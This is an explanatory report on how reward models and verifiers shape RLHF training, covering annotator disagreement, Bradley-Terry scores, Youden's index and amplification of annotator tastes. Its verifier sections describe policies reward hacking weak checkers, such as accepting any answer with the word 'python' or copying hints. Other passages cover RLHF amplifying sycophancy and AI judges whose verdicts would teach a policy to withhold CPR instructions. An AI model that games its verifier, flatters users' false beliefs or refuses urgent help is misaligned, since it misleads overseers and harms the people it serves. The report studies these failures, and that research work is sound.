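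Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer too. The same can happen in reinforcement learning when the policy and the verifier have similar origins. For example, SafeWork-R1 and its value verifier both started as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the verifier may have tended to miss mistakes that the policy inherited from that model.

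Using a different kind of system may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a separate class of products called decision models, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Similar training, overly literal reading, or unwritten conventions that human raters followed could explain this, but the data can't separate these causes.

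In one case from the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, a user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, that nobody there knew CPR and that an ambulance was on its way, and asked for step-by-step instructions. Three models gave them. OpenAI's specification called for help in preventing imminent harm, but also for generic advice and a disclaimer about lack of expertise. All three AI judges, each from a different company, marked all three answers as non-compliant, apparently because they read the specification literally. A developer who kept only unanimous verdicts would have kept these, and a policy trained on them would learn to withhold CPR instructions in an emergency.

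## What does a reward model learn when its labels are divided?

AI judges usually work from written criteria, but many reward models use annotators' choices between two answers to infer what people want. When annotators disagree, the model still has to give each answer a single score.

### From choices to scores

Most of these reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns the results of paired contests into ratings. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability P that an annotator prefers A is

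P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the gap between the scores gives

r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The right-hand side is the log odds that an annotator prefers A. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap between the two scores is ln 1.5 = 0.405. If 90% prefer A, the gap is ln 9 = 2.197, and an even split gives a gap of zero. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gap.

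*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The training penalty for each label is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If a share p of the labels favour A, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly p. In principle, a reward model can therefore record a 60–40 split as a small gap between the two scores. When the labels are unanimous, widening the gap always lowers this penalty, so the scores move apart until training stops or a separate penalty on large scores limits them.

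### A majority vote widens the gap

Suppose the population splits 60–40 and developers train the reward model on the majority label of five randomly chosen people. The label favours the larger side if at least three of the five do, which has probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Over many such pairs, the larger side wins 68.3% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.766, nearly twice the original.

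| Split in the population | Gap from individual labels | Gap from majority of three | Gap from majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.405 | 0.610 | 0.766 |
| 75–25 | 1.099 | 1.686 | 2.159 |
| 90–10 | 2.197 | 3.547 | 4.752 |

Larger panels exaggerate the gap more. With 25 people per pair, a 60–40 split produces a gap of 1.70, the same as individual labels would produce if about 85% of people agreed.

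This helps if the 40% have made mistakes. If they have a settled preference for the other answer, the reward model underestimates how common that preference is, and the policy then trains against the wider gap.

### The same labels from two different publics

Even individual labels do not show whether people have weak preferences or firmly disagree with each other. Suppose someone has quarrelled with a friend, and answer A advises an apology while answer B advises standing firm. In one town, everybody leans slightly towards A and would pick it 60% of the time. In another, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. A reward model would learn the same gap of 0.405 between the answers' scores from either town, although most people in the first town would be content with either answer and 40% of the second town would reject A every time.

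Asking people the same question twice would distinguish the two towns, because residents of the first would contradict themselves 48% of the time and residents of the second never would. Real annotators seem to fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". By the formula Gordon and colleagues used for toxicity labels, someone who contradicts themselves 32% of the time departs from their usual choice about 20% of the time, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

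Pooled comparisons can also hide which kinds of people are in the population. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal such hidden types in general, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. In this example, linking two comparisons made by each person would also distinguish the two populations.

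### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the first general analysis of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they applied or a momentary lapse in judgement.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it.

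Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 0.5 units each and the other 20% better off by 5 units each. The average effect is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.6, so the chatbot should mention it. But if all users pick the answer that suits them, 80% of the labels will favor the answer that leaves it out, and the reward model will learn to score that answer 1.386 higher.

Less consistent choices would help a little. If each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, high-income users pick the answer with the grant 37.8% of the time and low-income users pick it 99.3% of the time. Overall, users pick it 50.1% of the time, so the reward model scores the two answers almost equally. Mild preferences now produce mixed labels, but a user who gains 5 units from an answer and one who gains 50 both still pick it nearly every time, so their labels barely reflect the difference.

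*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that no method can always avoid this kind of loss if it sees only such comparisons. In the worst case, the best possible average benefit exceeds the average benefit of the selected answer by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5 the factor is about 2.5. It grows with β because people who choose very consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel.

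Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which ranking the reward model learns. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, it ranks answers by **Borda count**, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of beating another answer. The result can differ from majority rule. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the reward model ranks B first, because B beats another answer 70% of the time on average and A only 60%, even though most people prefer A.

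| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B gets the highest score although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. That may be a good outcome, since B is nobody's last choice. But without C in the comparisons, A would score higher than B, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third that hardly anyone wants. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the theorem with the average over the answers the developers draw for comparison, so the selection of answers becomes part of the voting rule.

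Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except with some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Random error can meet these conditions, but the deviations in the Pell Grant example do not, because they depend on what the answer mentions. The researchers also point out that counting strong preferences in full would not always be better, because the reward model might then favor the people with the most extreme views.

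The strength of a preference matters in a different way when annotators share a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study answers that endorse a user's false belief. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, these answers have a higher average score than corrections exactly when the log odds of annotators preferring them, averaged over pairs of one endorsing answer and one correction, are positive. Annotators can therefore favour the endorsing answer in most pairs and the corrections can still have the higher average score. For example, if annotators prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the average log odds are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 = −0.095, so the corrections score slightly higher.

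### When annotators use different criteria

Annotators' labels can also conflict because developers asked them different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic data set in which half of the labels mark the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the annotator answered. The researchers trained one model on each half and one on both halves. They then used each model to score a safe and a harmful answer to each jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

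| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. This can happen even when annotators label carefully, because a harmful answer can be the more helpful one, and an annotator who labels for helpfulness is right to pick it. The same could happen if annotators received one set of instructions and understood it in two ways. Nobody would then have a record of which interpretation each label followed.

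Opposing preferences can also leave a reward model with only superficial features to learn. Suppose half of the annotators want blunt advice and half want gentle advice, but 60% of both groups favour answers with bullet points. The labels on bluntness cancel out, but the model learns to score answers with bullet points 0.405 higher than answers without them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result from initial experiments, in which reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format.

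### Do reward models notice that people are divided?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two data sets that developers had released only in aggregated form. *MultiPref* has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. *HelpSteer2* has about 12,000 pairs, for which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in *MultiPref* and 24% in *HelpSteer2* were divided.

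They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | *MultiPref* | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
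| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. Their table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs themselves, and three of them agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Annotators may also be inconsistent, preferring the longer answer today and the shorter one next week. Most of the categories have little to do with values, although safety and refusals matter more in *MultiPref*, which includes prompts from a data set on harmful requests.

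The researchers next trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these labels, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave to the answer it preferred, on pairs held out of training.

| Type of pair | *MultiPref*, aggregated labels | *MultiPref*, all labels | *HelpSteer2*, aggregated labels | *HelpSteer2*, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
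| Annotators agree on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators are divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |

Training on every individual label made the models less confident, as the majority-vote calculation would suggest. But their confidence fell on all kinds of pairs, and they remained about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could identify the divided pairs. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.438 and 0.489 for the Bradley-Terry models and 0.400 for a much larger 70-billion-parameter reward model.

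These results fall short of the formula's prediction that a model fitting every pair perfectly would give divided pairs small gaps. One possible reason is that a reward model has to generalise from pairs it has seen to new ones. If it has learned to reward detail, it may give a large gap to any pair in which one answer is much more detailed, even when people disagree about whether the detail is welcome. Reward models that output a range of scores were somewhat better at finding divided pairs.

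An AI judge also declared a winner about as often when annotators were divided (73.8% of such pairs in *MultiPref*) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would not know that people disagreed.

### How often do people agree on the better answer?

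Early projects reported raw agreement of a little over 70% among OpenAI's contractors, who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and chatbot answers for InstructGPT. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary annotators' judgments with those of experts in the subject.

More recent projects vary widely in who judges and what they judge. *TaP* (2025) compares people's choices between answers to 300 prompts. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), PhD students judged each pair by a written criterion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science and programming. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

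| Study | Measure | Result | Disputed labels removed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raw agreement | 72% | Not stated |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raw agreement | 72.6% | Not stated |
| Yan and colleagues | Consistency with experts | About 70% | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MultiPref* | Weighted kappa | 0.268 | No |
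| Zhang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2* | Weighted kappa | 0.389 | No |
| *TaP* | Raw agreement | Nearly 80% | Not stated |
| *Omni-Reward* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.701 | Probably |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.890 | Yes |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Raw agreement | 56.0% | Not stated |

When annotators choose between two options and the order of the answers is arbitrary, kappa roughly equals PABAK. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of only 0.45, and nearly 80% corresponds to about 0.6. The 56.0% agreement on persuasiveness corresponds to 0.12, which matches the reported alpha of 0.118.

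Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Researchers comparing the 2020 summaries agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed.

Filtering considerably raised the highest figure in the table. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people each flipped a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement even though the choices were random. Wang and colleagues had six levels of preference and trained annotators, so the effect in their data is smaller, but they list filtering among the reasons for the high kappa. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports kappa at each stage of a similar process. For helpfulness,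 it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks and to 0.791 after further processing, with about half of all the annotations discarded by the developers.

Filtering a reward model's training data leaves few signs that people disagreed, and it doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate. In the 2020 summarization project, attempts to filter the data generally hurt accuracy, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

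### Can a reward model learn who labelled the data?

One annotator's taste can shape a reward model if that annotator supplies many of the labels. Suppose 40 annotators compare answers with and without an apology. One always picks the apology, and the rest are indifferent and pick at random. If all 40 supply the same number of labels, they choose the apology 51.25% of the time and the model learns a reward gap of 0.05. If the one who always picks the apology supplies 30% of the labels, those figures rise to 65% and 0.62.

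This can happen even if the model isn't told who labelled what. But if the enthusiast labelled all the medical questions and nothing else, the model could learn to reward apologies only in medical answers, because the topic would indicate who the annotator was.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, first showed how well a model can pick up such clues. They studied three data sets for which crowdworkers wrote questions or sentences, with a few workers producing most of the examples. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise the five most prolific writers in each set. On *CommonsenseQA*, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, its F1 scores for these writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

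They then tested models on examples from workers whose writing was absent from the training data. On *OpenBookQA*, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of unseen workers. The results for *CommonsenseQA* were mixed. To check whether the new workers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved some examples by individual prolific workers into the training data. Accuracy on those workers' remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points in both data sets, which suggests that unfamiliar style caused much of the difficulty. The third data set, with 380 workers and over 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

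These workers wrote the texts, whereas annotators for a reward model usually choose between texts that a language model wrote. The reward model therefore can't recognise annotators by their writing style, so the drop of up to 23 points is weak evidence about what would happen with preference labels. The risk is greater when annotators also write the prompts, as some of OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will favour agreement with the user more strongly when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, because people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

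OpenAI's InstructGPT project tested this more directly by dividing its labellers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the groups shared. But all the labellers belonged to one team of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the results could not show whether the team's shared preferences differed from the public's.

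## When do a verifier's random errors merely slow learning?

A reward model trained on labels that annotators disagreed on will misjudge some answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on those errors. If the errors are random, the policy can still learn from a verifier that is wrong surprisingly often. Most of the evidence comes from code and mathematics, where researchers can check each answer against tests or a known solution.

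### Youden's index

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Its **true positive rate** is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its **false positive rate** is the share of wrong answers it accepts. **Youden's index**, J, is the first minus the second. A verifier that accepts 85% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones has

J = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, J is 0, and if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, J is negative. J can be low even when accuracy is high. If 90% of answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0.

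### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how a verifier's random errors affect GRPO, a training method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

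Suppose half of the policy's answers are wrong. With the verifier above, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.25. The overall average is 0.55, and the standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. Dividing the 0.60 difference in reward by the standard deviation gives a difference in average advantage of about 1.2. With a perfect verifier it would be 1/0.50 = 2, so the flawed verifier trains the policy in the right direction at about 60% of the speed of a perfect one.

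In general, let p be the share of wrong answers to a prompt, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. In its simplest form, the result is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

As long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers, every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they almost disappear. When J is zero, there is no systematic change, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as a change in how fast the policy learns but not in where it ends up. As a rough rule, a J of 0.5 doubles the number of training steps needed.

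The slowdown gets worse late in training. Once only 5% of answers are wrong, the example verifier trains the policy at about a third of the speed of a perfect one. It still rejects 15% of the correct answers, which makes real mistakes harder to pick out.

Random errors can also change where training ends if developers penalise drift from the original model. Training then settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance, with some wrong answers remaining. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so more wrong answers remain, however long training lasts.

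### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs, and then randomly reversed some of the verdicts. They used no drift penalty.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
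| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved about 13%, so the results change direction where the theory predicts. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

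The formula can explain why the two rows with a J of 0.3 differ. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts no wrong answers rarely gives a reward, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. The advantage gap is 1.55 for that verifier and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they randomly chose some groups of answers and reversed every verdict in them, which reversed the direction of the training step for each of those groups. At a rate of 20%, 80% of groups push the model in the right direction and 20% push it in the wrong one, so net progress is 60% of normal, which is also J. The score below is roughly the share of unit tests passed on 90 new problems, taken at each run's best point.

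| Groups reversed | J | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

Plesner and colleagues caution that their data are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points at the 20% rate. The model also improved from 0.487 to 0.599 when J was zero, which seems to contradict the theory. But the researchers had kept a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn the format.

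How errors are grouped also matters. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered the best score to 0.864, a bigger loss than from reversing 30% of whole groups, though the 0.864 figure comes from only two runs. Individual reversals scramble the ranking within a group, while whole-group reversals leave most rankings intact.

They also tried 25 combinations of false negative rates (correct answers rejected) and false positive rates (wrong answers accepted), each between 5% and 50%. The best score stayed between 0.84 and 0.91 in 23 of them and fell to 0.78 when both rates were 50%. Each combination was run essentially once. These runs can't show which kind of error is worse, because each error applied to a whole group. If only one kind occurred, every tested answer in the group got the same reward, leaving nothing to compare.

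Results with real AI judges were less reassuring. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. One trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's scores for it kept rising, a pattern that random reversals would not produce.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their frequency. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, versus 75.9% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a drift penalty and a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Training in that study also lacked a standard limit on the size of updates, which may account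 for part of the loss.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics test when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. The formula predicts no gain from random rewards, because J is zero for them. Researchers still disagree about whether the training algorithm strengthened useful behaviours the model already had or whether the model had memorised some of the test. The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

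### Errors that recur on the same tasks

Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. If a set of unit tests misses a bug, it will accept the same faulty program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a stricter set (about 105 per problem), with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

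The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but on new problems the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training. Follow-up runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, although the test for one of them was weak.

That supports the optimistic view, at least for small models and short training. But the errors were spread very unevenly across problems. On problems that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the clean ones. Sixteen sample programs per problem from the untrained model predicted where this would happen, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On inspection, about half of the programs that failed were actually wrong. Many of the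 others failed because the stricter tests were faulty.

In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training favoured only wrong programs. An average J hides this. Suppose a verifier has a J of 0.7 on 90% of prompts and −0.2 on the rest. If correct answers are equally common on both kinds of prompt, its overall J is still 0.61. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, so wrong answers would come to dominate on the remaining 10% unless what the model learned from the other prompts carried over. Zhang looked for such damage on new problems with leaky tests. The first model lost 1.6 points but the second gained, so it is unclear whether the leaks did lasting harm.

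### When J is positive and learning still fails

The formula assumes that every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of being accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that assumption by training two models on arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. A verifier that also accepted near misses did lasting harm. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, which brought J close to zero, and learning stalled.

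In another run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". It never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, yet the policy's accuracy fell almost to zero. Developers therefore can't rely on a positive J when acceptance depends on wording the policy controls.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced a similar failure with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits by following rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made cheating easy by also including copied hints in the model's initial training, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how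 often it does.

They also prove that developers can't detect the problem from the training record, because its prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, so developers need labels from a source that can identify which accepted answers are wrong.

### Do these results carry over to values?

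None of these experiments trained a policy on labels for value expression. The results probably apply best to an AI judge that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answer. If those changes are unrelated to the answer's content, they resemble the random reversals in the experiments and should mostly slow training.

Annotators' random mistakes affect the policy differently from a verifier's random errors, because the policy learns from a reward model trained on the annotators' labels. Once trained, the reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. The random mistakes largely cancel out in its training if there are many labels, but with few labels they can become a lasting error. For example, if annotators mislabel three of the five training answers that mention grandparents, the reward model may keep scoring answers about grandparents wrongly. Such an error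 is more like Zhang's leaky tests than like an independent random error in each verdict.

When annotators share a taste, the assumption that fails is that errors are unrelated to features the policy can vary. Suppose a verifier for humility accepts 85% of humble answers. Among answers that lack humility, it accepts 94% of those with an apology and 2% of the rest. If a quarter of the answers that lack humility contain an apology, the false positive rate is

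0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.25

and J is 0.60, as in the first example. But an empty apology already earns more than real humility. If the policy starts adding apologies to all its answers that lack humility, the false positive rate rises to 0.94 and J falls to −0.09.

More labels from annotators with the same taste would not expose this. Random mistakes in the labels used for checking are less dangerous. If half of the answers are truly humble and annotators are 87.4% accurate, as in an earlier example, a J of 0.60 will appear to be about 0.45, which is too low but has the right sign.

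If there is no correct label, J is undefined until somebody decides whose judgement counts. Suppose two groups of readers each find humility in 50 of 100 answers, but only 20 answers are in both sets. A verifier that always matches the first group has a J of 1 by that group's labels. By the second group's labels, it accepts 20 of the 50 humble answers and 30 of the 50 others, so J is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Training with this verifier would improve the policy by the first group's labels and make it worse by the second's.

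A written definition can settle which answers count as correct, but it may leave out things people care about. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies on written criteria, including some for medical answers. With a weak AI judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share did not rise. Yet AI judges that had not been given the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts.

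## Does reinforcement learning amplify the tastes of particular annotators?

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in annotators' labels into a pattern that appears in nearly every answer a model gives. The size of this effect depends on how strongly developers optimize the model for reward and on whether the annotators' tastes cancel out when developers pool the labels.

### How training reweights responses

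With the usual penalty for drift, the goal of training is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from π₀.

For each prompt, the policy that achieves this goal best is

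π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If one response scores 0.5 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 10.

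Shapira and colleagues used this solution to work out what happens to any feature of the responses, such as whether they contain an apology. Let g be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses, and it is positive if responses with the feature have larger weights on average. The feature doesn't have to cause the high scores. If apologetic answers tend to be more detailed and the reward model gives detailed answers higher scores, apologies will become more common.

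If the starting policy always apologises or never does, g is constant, so the covariance is zero and training can't change how often the policy apologises.

### One enthusiast among five annotators

Suppose half of the starting policy's responses contain an apology and the responses are otherwise equally good. Five annotators compare the same number of pairs. Four are indifferent, and the fifth picks the apology 90% of the time. The pooled preference for apologies is

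(0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 58%

and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323.

At β = 10, an apologetic response has a weight of e^3.23 = 25.2. If the other responses score zero, each has a weight of 1. Half of the responses are apologetic at first, so Z is the average of the two weights, 13.1. The covariance is 0.5 × 25.2 − 0.5 × 13.1 = 6.05. Dividing this by Z gives 0.46, so apologies rise by 46 percentage points, from 50% of responses to 96%.

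| Optimization pressure (β) | Apologies, one enthusiast in 5 | Apologies, one enthusiast in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 54.0% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 57.9% |

With five annotators and a β above about 7, the policy apologises in more than 90% of its responses, although even the enthusiast picked the apology only 90% of the time. With 100 annotators, the enthusiast has little effect at any of these values of β.

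The effect also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of its responses contain an apology, the five annotators' labels raise that to 20% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues observe that a feature hardly changes when the starting policy almost never varies it. But this limit weakens with stronger optimization, and the same 1% becomes 87% at β = 20.

### Picking the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the policy write N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for it:

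change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. The formula uses only the ranking of the responses, so the size of the score gap has no effect. Suppose half of the starting policy's responses apologize, and each of these scores slightly higher than every response that doesn't. The best of five responses then contains an apology if any of the five does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%. That would be true even if only one annotator in 100 were an enthusiast and the score gap were 0.016.

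In practice, responses differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a gap of 0.016 would rarely decide which one scores highest. A larger pool still helps with best-of-N, but only if those other differences outweigh the remaining quirk.

### When the public really is divided

Now suppose the labels are an accurate sample and 60% of the public prefers answer A to answer B. The score gap is 0.405. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often, training with β = 5 makes it give A 88% of the time.

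In both cases, the five annotators' 58% preference becomes 83% under the same optimization pressure. In the first case, the public is indifferent, and a larger pool of annotators would correct the error. In the second, the public shares the annotators' preference, so hiring more of them would change nothing. A developer with only one set of labels can't tell which case applies, but labels from a second, independently recruited pool would probably show whether the public shares the preference.

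*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of the second case "preference collapse." If 51% of people prefer one answer and developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without penalizing drift from the original model, the best-scoring policy gives that answer every time.

The KL penalty doesn't solve this, even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, a policy that starts at 50–50 reproduces a 60–40 split in people's preferences. A policy that starts by giving A 80% of the time ends at 86%, and one that starts at 20% ends at 27%. The penalty preserves part of the starting policy's lean, even though that policy was never meant to represent public opinion. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other measures of drift from the same broad family doesn't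 remove this bias.

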